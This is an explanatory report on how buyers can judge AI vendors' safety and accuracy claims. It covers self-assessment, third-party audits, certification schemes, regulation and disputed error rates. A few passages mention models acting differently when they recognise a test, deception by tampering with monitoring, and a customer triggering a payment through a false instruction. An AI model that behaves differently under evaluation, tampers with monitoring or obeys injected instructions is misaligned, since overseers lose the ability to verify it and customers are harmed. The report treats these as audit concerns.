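Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, a page in its developer guide, tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for any generated reply they share. For most use cases, it recommends that a person check each reply before end users see it. That advice suits Service Replies, where an employee already reads the draft. For the airline's assistant, checking every reply would take 10,000 hours a month, and the airline would lose most of the benefit of an agent.

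It makes sense for the deployer to do some of the work, because Salesforce can't know the airline's refund rules and its customers adapt the same product to very different tasks. The company therefore argues in its submission to the OECD that developers should assess the harms they can reasonably foresee. The airline is better placed to correct a policy page, restrict the agent's access to bookings and decide which questions go to staff.

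But the airline can't retrain the toxicity classifier, inspect the model provider's servers or turn on masking that Salesforce has disabled. A deployer held responsible for every reply bears the consequences of faults it can't fix. Stanford HAI calls the ownership of AI systems "ill-specified" and says it is unclear whether the companies that develop them or the customers that buy them should be accountable. The Air Canada decision did not settle this, because no supplier was a party to the case.

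A fairer contract would assign each duty to the party that can carry it out. Salesforce could promise to report how often its classifier misses harmful replies, and the airline could promise to correct an outdated page within a day. Each would be liable for failures in its own part. They would still need a rule for failures that involve both, such as a wrong deadline caused by an outdated page and a badly tuned search tool.

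### The case for letting vendors assess themselves

Vendors can study users' private conversations, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs and OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning both relied on these conversations, and both companies published unflattering results. An outside tester with a few thousand invented prompts would probably not have found a problem that occurs once in 1,300 conversations, let alone measured it.

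Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for independent certification, but two of their observations also support the vendors' case. Capable models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, and a test before launch covers only one moment in a product's life. Both are reasons to study how products behave in real use, and vendors hold most of that data. Salesforce also uses its own agents internally before selling them, which gives its staff early experience of the agents' faults.

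Vendors can also act on what they find. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the airline's conversations, or about 67 a day. About 130 customers are affected if the vendor notices and repairs it in two days, compared with about 2,000 if the airline has to wait 30 days for an outside report. Salesforce's 2025 impact report describes a real repair. Key functions of Agentforce had required a mouse, and information for screen readers was missing. After working with accessibility specialists, the developers added keyboard control and better descriptions for blind users.

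These advantages support the widely accepted view that vendors should test their products, but they don't establish that buyers should believe the results. The tests are valuable because vendors have access that others lack, which also makes the results hard to check.

### Objections to self-assessment

Vendors can be criticised for choosing the definitions themselves, including what counts as safety. They can reply that somebody has to choose, and that a published definition is open to criticism. The reply is sound where the vendor publishes enough detail. The airline can see that Salesforce's list of toxicity categories doesn't include wrong deadlines. It can't check the "defined thresholds" in Salesforce's internal reviews, because the impact report doesn't give them.

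Vendors can also mislead buyers with honest test results by publishing only the best ones. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and the vendor runs ten tests of 100 questions each. By chance, the best of the ten scores will be about 94% on average, and a buyer who sees only that score will expect 40% fewer errors than the product makes. Vendors sometimes disclose weaknesses, as Salesforce did with its sales agent, but buyers can't tell from a few admissions what else the company found. It would be better for vendors to commit in advance to a fixed set of measures and publish all of them every year, including those that get worse.

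The third objection, raised by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, is that a company can cut back its internal governance without outsiders noticing much. They cite Meta disbanding its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminating its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganising its safety teams. Companies can answer that the work may continue elsewhere, and Microsoft does still have a central process for checking products before release. Closing a team therefore doesn't prove that standards fell, but a buyer who reads only the annual report can't tell whether the remaining staff have the time and authority to stop a launch.

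The airline can protect itself against such changes through its contract. It could require the vendor to report the same failure rates every quarter, keep the logs available to the airline, and give the airline 30 days' notice and a right to cancel before weakening or removing a control. The notice requirement would have covered Salesforce's decision to switch off masking for agents.

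## Independent audits, certificates and tests

A buyer who doesn't want to rely on a vendor's own account of its product can test the product or find somebody else who has. *First-party* assurance comes from the seller, as with Salesforce's internal reviews. *Second-party* assurance comes from the buyer, as when the airline tests an assistant before signing a contract. *Third-party* assurance comes from an assessor who is neither. These terms describe who did the checking, not how thorough it was. A third-party assessor, for example, may have spent an afternoon with a public chatbot or a year inside the company that makes it.

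### What each kind of check examines

Vendors use "independently assessed" for several kinds of check, which support different conclusions.

| Kind of check | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Access | What the report concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An organisation's activities, records, technology and claims | A standard, a law or the claims themselves | Records, staff and often non-public systems | Whether the criteria are met, and how sure the auditor is |
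| Attestation | A statement by managers, for instance about their controls | Criteria fixed beforehand | The evidence behind the statement | An opinion on whether the statement is fair |
| Certification | A person, process, management system or product | A published standard | Whatever the scheme requires | Pass or fail, for a fixed period |
| Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | A high-risk system, before sale | The Act's requirements | Full, because the provider often does it | A declaration that the system complies |
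| Benchmark | Answers to a fixed set of questions | A scoring rule | Usually only the ability to send questions | A score, or a grade such as AILuminate's |
| Red-team test | Behaviour under deliberate attack | A list of outcomes to prevent | Anything from the public product to the model's internals | The attacks that worked |

The categories overlap, because an audit can include a benchmark and a red-team test and can lead to a certificate. The airline should therefore ask for the report itself. "Independently tested for safety" might mean that a laboratory sent 500 hostile prompts to the underlying model, which would not test whether the product states refund deadlines correctly.

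### One engagement, from scope to published opinion

Suppose the airline has updated its policy pages and repaired its search tool, and wants to publish this claim: "In November 2026, at least 97% of our assistant's answers about refunds were correct." It hires an outside assessor to check it.

1. *Scope.* They agree to cover the whole assistant as customers used it, in English and Turkish, for the month of November. They leave out bias, security and training data, and record that they have done so.
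2. *Criteria.* They adopt the airline's own definition of an accurate answer, which covers omissions as well as false statements. The assessor decides borderline cases.
3. *Independence.* The assessor declares any business with the airline or its vendor and confirms that it did not help to build the assistant. The fee is the same whatever the result.
4. *Access.* The airline provides the complete logs, the retrieved passages and every version of its refund rules. The assessor compares the number of conversations in the logs with the number on the vendor's invoice, to make sure that none are missing.
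5. *Interviews.* *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers tools for this step, including a matrix of who is responsible for what, questions for each role, and a rubric that grades both the process and its results. The assessor might ask two managers who can switch the assistant off, and find that each names the other.
6. *Testing.* The assessor draws 1,000 refund conversations at random. Two people read each one without seeing the other's verdict, which takes 100 hours in total. They find 19 wrong answers.
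7. *Right of reply.* The airline reads the draft report and may correct facts. It shows that one of the 19 answers was right because an older rule applied to that customer's ticket.
8. *Opinion.* The assessor publishes its conclusion with the criteria and exclusions.

Eighteen wrong answers in 1,000 is 1.8%. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 2.7%, so the sample supports the airline's claim. It would not have supported a claim of 98% accuracy, even though 98.2% of the sampled answers were right.

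Suppose also that seven of the wrong answers came from the 100 conversations in Turkish. The error rate is then 7% in Turkish and 1.2% in English, so an opinion that gave only the overall result would mislead Turkish speakers. A better opinion might read: "At least 97% of the assistant's refund answers in November 2026 met the attached criteria. Seven of the 100 Turkish answers we read did not. We did not examine bias, security or training data. This opinion lapses if the airline changes the model, the search tool or its refund rules."

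The last sentence follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Accountants would call this opinion *reasonable assurance*. For *limited assurance*, which EY gave on Salesforce's environmental data, they report only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

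ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies this in a statement of applicability. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

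ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the companies that certify vendors' AI management systems. It covers what their auditors need to know and how they should plan an audit. A national accreditation body can assess a certifier against the standard. The certifier checks the vendor's management system, and the vendor checks the product.

The certificate is evidence that a vendor has a working process, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. A vendor whose assistant gets 6% of refund questions wrong could keep its certificate if it measured the errors, assessed the risk and followed its own procedure for dealing with them. International rules for certifiers forbid companies to use the mark of a certified management system to suggest that a product is certified.

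Salesforce's certificate for its AI management system is of this kind. An airline that receives one from a vendor should check its scope, which may cover only some products or offices, and ask for the statement of applicability. The certificate is most useful for assessing what a product test can't show, such as whether anyone will investigate a fault the airline reports.

### SOC 2 with AIUC-1

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a certification that combines a check on controls with tests of behaviour. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

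SOC 2 is the AICPA's long-established framework for checking controls at companies that handle other companies' data. An accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls and, if the company wishes, on its controls for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The security criteria don't test whether an assistant's answers are correct, so an assistant could meet them and still give customers the wrong refund deadline.

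*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) explains that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, adds technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai considers the combination promising, but she runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance. AIUC, which also deals in insurance for AI agents, has mixed incentives. An insurer loses money if it covers bad agents, so it has a reason to test them properly, but a certificate that few products could obtain would attract few customers.

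Quarterly retests reduce the time a fault can go unnoticed. If an update causes a fault in 1% of the airline's conversations, and can arrive at any time between tests, the next quarterly test is about 45 days away on average. By then the fault has affected about 3,000 customers, compared with about 12,000 if tests are annual. A test that uses a random sample of 100 conversations would also miss the fault more than a third of the time. The airline still needs its own monitoring between tests.

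### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system usually carries out the conformity assessment alone. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For some biometric systems, a *notified body* (an outside assessor designated by a member state) must take part if the provider has not fully applied the relevant European standards. High-risk AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body. A substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment.

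The refund assistant does not need a conformity assessment because it is not a high-risk use. If the airline bought a system to rank applicants for cabin crew jobs, the vendor would have to complete one. The vendor would normally assess the system itself (first-party assurance) before applying the CE mark, but it could face inspection by the authorities and penalties for a false declaration.

These duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendments left the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged for the listed uses. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes "more cosmetic than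 real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. People who think the Act demands too little could make the same complaint.

### Singapore's pilot and the UK's roadmap

Singapore has concentrated on how to test deployed products. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested whole applications rather than models alone. The organisers concluded that deployers should first work out which risks matter in their own setting, should not expect suitable test data to exist already, and should test the steps inside an application as well as its final output. They also advised caution when using AI models to judge outputs. These lessons apply to the airline's assistant, where a search failure and a model error can produce the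 same wrong answer. Because the participants volunteered, the pilot is better evidence of how to test products than of their quality.

The UK has concentrated on the assessors. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of the assurance services on the market as unclear. Some certifications for AI assurance skills existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites the World Privacy Forum, which reported that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

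The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. Best practice is still changing, so certifying methods could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Firms offer such different services that common accreditation requirements would be hard to write. The government planned for a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assessors need from the companies they examine. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products.

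The roadmap is also meant to grow the UK's assurance market, which it estimates was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Selling more assurance would serve that aim whether or not AI products improved.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. Higher levels require the auditor to take less on trust.

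| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through the API, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
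| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internals, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

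The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 could be achieved immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that a three-week evaluation through the API found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. The difference matters to a buyer because an AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements. The paper concedes that some other fields would not call AAL-1 work an audit.

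The levels do not cover companies that only deploy AI, such as the airline. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit of a downstream company can be fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it uses. This is right for claims that depend on the developer, such as a promise to delete customers' conversations, but too strong for the airline's claim about refunds, which a random sample of answers can support regardless of who made the model or how it works.

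Several of the paper's contributors have a stake in assurance. Two work for AIUC and one for UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. Others belong to METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for developers. Their experience makes the paper's estimates of access and time more credible, but their stake is a reason for caution about the conclusion that the world needs much more auditing.

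### What makes an independent verdict credible

The case for relying on a third party has five premises:

1. The assessor has access to the evidence that bears on the claim.
2. The assessor is competent to interpret it.
3. The assessor has no conflict of interest.
4. The criteria are valid, so that meeting them shows what the claim says.
5. The assessor is free to publish an unfavourable result.

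An assessor can satisfy the third premise completely and still produce a worthless report because one of the others fails.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check refund answers, an auditor needs only the airline's logs and policy pages. But an auditor who can only question a model cannot verify that its developer removed personal data from the training set. In comments on a Californian policy report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American civil liberties organisation, cites researchers who argue that rigorous audits need information about training and deployment as well as the ability to question the model.

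Developers often decide how much access to give assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This flexibility saves effort on pointless tests, but it also lets the company being assessed choose what the assessor sees and when.

**Payment.** The company under assessment usually pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. An assessor with two equal clients loses half its income if one leaves over a harsh report, compared with 5% for an assessor with 20. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to disclose financial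 relationships, to have several sources of income at AAL-2 and above and, from AAL-3, to take no money from the companies they audit.

Companies also usually choose their assessor. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on frontier AI, argues that conflict-of-interest rules can't fix this. Suppose each of three honest assessors has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their mistakes are independent, a vendor that hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49% chance of a clean result (1 − 0.8³), even though no assessor has done anything wrong. Requiring vendors to disclose every assessment they commission would expose the practice, and having a regulator or pool of buyers assign the assessors would prevent it.

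Assessors who take no money from developers may still depend on them for access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence. An assessor whose whole business requires privileged access would find it harder to publish a harsh report.

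An audit can be useful even if the company under review pays for it. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but in the United States a public oversight board inspects the auditors' work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Until one exists, a buyer has to judge the assessor as well as the vendor.

**Scope.** A report can be accurate about the part an assessor examined but misleading about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms, all of which could affect the airline.

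- The auditor examines the vendor's best-known model, but the airline's assistant runs on a cheaper one.
- The auditor tests the assistant with a strict filter, and the vendor later relaxes it.
- The model and the refund tool are each safe alone, but together they let a customer trigger a payment by typing a false instruction.
- The chat window is secure, but an attacker can reach the logs through a poorly protected internal system.

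Continuous monitoring would catch the relaxed filter. To catch the others, the auditor has to start with a full list of the systems involved. The airline can protect itself by asking which product, version and settings the assessor examined, and what the contract excluded.

**Publication.** An assessor that needs non-public information normally works under a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The airline's contract with its assessor should therefore set the terms of publication before the work starts. For instance, it could give the airline 20 days to correct factual errors and then let the assessor publish its opinion, favourable or not.

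### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers for companies with frontier models: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave; an internal team that checks those controls; an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work; and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that staff fix any problems. The accord creates no new legal duties, but President Trump described it as morally binding.

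Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

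The accord therefore commits the companies to independent assessment but does not ensure that the five premises hold. Desai points out that it does not define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She would gain from stricter rules that favoured accredited firms like hers, but she is right about the omission. A company that hired a firm for three weeks of tests through an API and one that gave its auditor a year of access to staff and records would both have "hired an external auditor".

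The timetable weakens the fourth premise too. The companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards are the companies' own. An auditor might confirm that a company meets standards that are too low. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, so buyers will benefit only if the company releases them.

Even a rigorous audit under the accord would leave most of the airline's questions unanswered. The accord focuses on dangers that developers of frontier models reasonably prioritise, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could confirm that all the controls work without checking how often an assistant gives the wrong refund deadline.

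### CDT's conditions for a public scheme

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) reviews proposals ranging from audits of particular uses to a government body that approves models before release. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on hiring tools, under which audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

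Each warning implies a condition that a scheme has to meet. The scheme has to examine how harm comes about, which at the airline may be through an outdated policy page rather than the model. It has to count ordinary losses, such as a family's missed refund, as well as catastrophes. It also must not help the company that pays for it avoid responsibility for harm.

The third condition conflicts with an argument that Brundage and colleagues make for audits. They expect an audit to help companies show, before anything goes wrong, that they took reasonable care, which would reduce their legal uncertainty. Companies probably need some reward of this kind before they will pay for an audit. But giving them legal protection for the certificate alone would be dangerous. If Air Canada's chatbot had been certified, Jake Moffatt would still have received wrong advice. A fair rule would let a company use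 an audit as evidence of care only for the risks that the auditor examined, and would leave the customer's claim intact.

### Objections about cost and confidentiality

Cost is the most practical objection to independent audits. Even an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 or more, which most small developers can't afford. The UK's roadmap cites a survey on cybersecurity certification, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the price. If only large vendors can afford assurance, buyers who insist on it will strengthen those vendors' position.

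One good reply is Desai's argument that expectations should match the risks, so that a small firm with a low-risk product needs less. Another is that many buyers can share the cost of auditing a widely used model. If 2,000 business customers rely on one $500,000 audit, it comes to $250 each, far less than each would pay to repeat it. A shared audit can't cover the airline's own policy pages, but a company with 200,000 conversations a month can manage the 100 hours of reading in the refund example.

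Companies also object that assessors would see trade secrets, personal data or information that could help attackers. The UK government found that firms may withhold information for this reason, and that some fear sharing too much because they lack clear guidance on what an assessor needs. The European think tank interface argues that outside evaluators can work in protected settings that keep commercially sensitive details secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under contracts that penalise leaks. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that protects both the company's model and the assessor's tests, though only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

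These methods protect secrets from the assessor's carelessness, but the public still can't inspect the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the board and publish a redacted summary. The summary should at least keep the scope, criteria, exclusions and failure rates, which would not normally reveal how a model works. A large customer such as the airline could also ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, as buyers already do with SOC 2 reports.

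## Vendors' claims compared with independent findings

When a vendor and an independent evaluator publish different figures for the same property of a product, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have used different definitions, asked different questions or tested different versions. Buyers need to know the reason, because a figure is only useful to them if it describes something close to their own use.

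### Legal research tools

In 2023 the legal publisher LexisNexis advertised that its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its rival Thomson Reuters also told lawyers that grounding answers in real case law would avoid invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024. They wrote 202 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and put the questions to the companies' tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

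By that definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool in 33% and GPT-4 in 43%. Retrieval reduced hallucinations but was far from eliminating them.

LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that the answers were perfect. The study does not refute this claim, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence beside it. But a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would probably have expected more than working links. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers used the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. That could also be true, because many of the study's questions were deliberately hard and some rested on a false premise. The 33% therefore does not estimate how often the tool failed in ordinary work.

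Thomson Reuters at first refused to let the researchers use the Westlaw tool, so they tested another of its products. The company then objected that they had tested the wrong one, and gave them access to the Westlaw tool after the first version of the study came out.

Products have improved since the Stanford test. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three specialised legal tools and ChatGPT each answered about 80% of its research questions accurately, compared with about 70% for lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, so the results don't show whether the two products Stanford tested have improved.

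A contract can also forbid a customer to test the product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a startup that offered a prominent law school an early licence for its generative AI platform, on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, and Ho and colleagues suspect it may have been standard wording. US federal agencies have firmer protection, because government rules require them to keep their right to test AI tools in public-facing or high-stakes settings. The airline should check for such a clause before it signs, since it could otherwise breach its contract by sampling its own assistant's answers.

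### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after concluding that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

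Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucinations under a scale of severity. Pieces also said it had spent several years building a scale for errors in hospital summaries because the industry had no common one.

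Texas did not publish its own error rate, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the advertised figure was. The claim was also hard to assess because its meaning depends on the word "severe". Rangel (2024), *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, a law firm's summary of the case, omits that word and so gives a much stronger claim, a hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. A hospital manager could easily make the same mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a second claim, a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The two claims give the same rate, though critical errors ought to be rarer than severe ones, or at least different from them.

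The unit matters as much as the definition. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 5,000 summaries. A rate of one per 100,000 summaries would be 20 times lower. Either claim would need a very large test. To support a limit of one in 100,000 summaries with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, by the rule of three. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of reading.

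The settlement imposed no fine, but it requires Pieces to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable harms and misuses, and to avoid unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company must explain its metrics or have a third-party auditor substantiate them. Rangel reports that these duties run through 2029, though the company noted that the state can end them after a year on request. Letting the company choose explanation over an audit is a weak point, because a hospital that knows how a company calculates its error rate still can't check the calculation without the data.

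### Two detectors of AI-written text

Workado, an American company, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers and other writers. In its complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, traced that figure to its source.

Workado did not build the model behind its detector. Students in Norway developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They trained it on summaries of academic articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and measured 98.3% accuracy on academic text. They also published results for a mixture of human and AI text that was not academic, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado advertised the 98.3% figure for blog posts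 and marketing copy, and for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, without testing the tool on any of them.

The FTC's own summary of these results is also open to criticism. Its April 2025 press release called 53% the detector's "accuracy rate" and compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. If that figure and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector correctly passed about 96% of the human ones, while a coin toss would have passed half. The comparison is fair for a marketer checking whether a detector will catch her AI-written copy, but unfair for a teacher trying to avoid accusing an honest student.

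Workado settled. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* reports that the company could not be reached for comment. Under the final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, Workado may claim that a detector is effective only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order, and report on its compliance for several years. The airline could add a similar rule to its contract, requiring the vendor to support any accuracy figure it quotes with a test on the kind of question that customers ask.

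Pangram Labs' detector, which the company advertises as wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000, did much better in an independent test. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared it with two commercial rivals and an open-source detector, using about 2,000 human-written passages of several kinds and AI versions from several models. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed AI text. It was also the only detector that kept false alarms below 0.5% without missing much AI text. The open-source detector, which is from the same family of models as Workado's, did far worse.

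This supports Pangram's general claim but can't confirm the exact figure. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 2,000 human texts, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 0.15%, or 15 in 10,000. A test that large is more than enough for choosing between detectors. A university that planned to check 100,000 essays a year would need a larger one, because a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10 wrongly accused students and a rate of 15 in 10,000 would mean 150.

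### Chatbots' answers about elections

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested how well chatbots answered voters' questions. In the largest test, Claude had a high error rate, and Anthropic's reply focused on which version of Claude the testers had used.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of 600 election-related requests, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Half of the requests were harmful, such as a request to generate false information about an election, and half were legitimate. The test therefore measured whether the models refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, but not whether they gave voters correct deadlines.

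A second test came closer to measuring accuracy. Anthropic asked more than 600 questions about the midterms and found that the two models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. The company concluded that people who ask about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a model that searches may still miss the right page, and a product can go wrong at several steps after the search.

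The outside results appeared in October. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test that the nonprofit commissioned from Dewey Digital. The testers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

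In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate on these questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. The products gave no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

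Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The objection is reasonable because the Claude.ai website includes instructions on political neutrality in every conversation, shows a banner that sends people who ask about voting to the nonpartisan service TurboVote, and lets Claude search the web when search is on. Testers using the developer interface see no banner and have to supply the instructions and turn on search themselves. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. Microsoft, whose Copilot had the second-highest rate, said it had since improved its election answers.

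Neither side's statement shows how often Claude misled voters on the website. An average over two routes can hide a large difference between them. If half of Claude's answers came from each route, and 50% were wrong through the developer interface but only 16% on the website, the overall rate would still be one in three. "Comparable results" rules out a gap that large, if the website sample was big enough. The testers could settle this by asking the same questions through both routes on the same day and reporting the results separately, as Encarnación and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

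Anthropic's own figures suggest that a lack of searching can't fully explain the errors if the website results were comparable. In April, the company found that Claude answered 5% to 8% of questions without a search. Even if all of those answers were wrong, they would account for only about a quarter of a one-in-three error rate. The rest would have to come from answers that relied on poor sources or misread good ones. This is only a rough check, because the company asked different questions and may have deployed newer models by October.

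A voter who reads a wrong deadline and then clicks through the banner to TurboVote may still vote on time, so a test that scores only the answer's text leaves out a real safeguard. However, many people will not click, and in the Air Canada case the tribunal found that a correct link beside a wrong answer did not excuse the company.

Testers have faced this problem since at least the previous election. Dataconomy noted that a 2024 test of five models' election answers also used the developer interface and might not reflect what the public saw. Testers still use such interfaces because they can send thousands of questions through them in an hour. If the airline tests an assistant this way, it should expect the vendor to raise the same objection, so it should run at least a few hundred questions through its own chat window.

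Other tests from 2026 show how much the reported failure rate depends on the definition of a bad answer. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. About 12% of all answers were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the 13.9% in the other result. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher rate from Forum AI's test in May, with at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. Those questions came from a study of news and geopolitics, where an answer can contain many more facts than a reply about a registration deadline.

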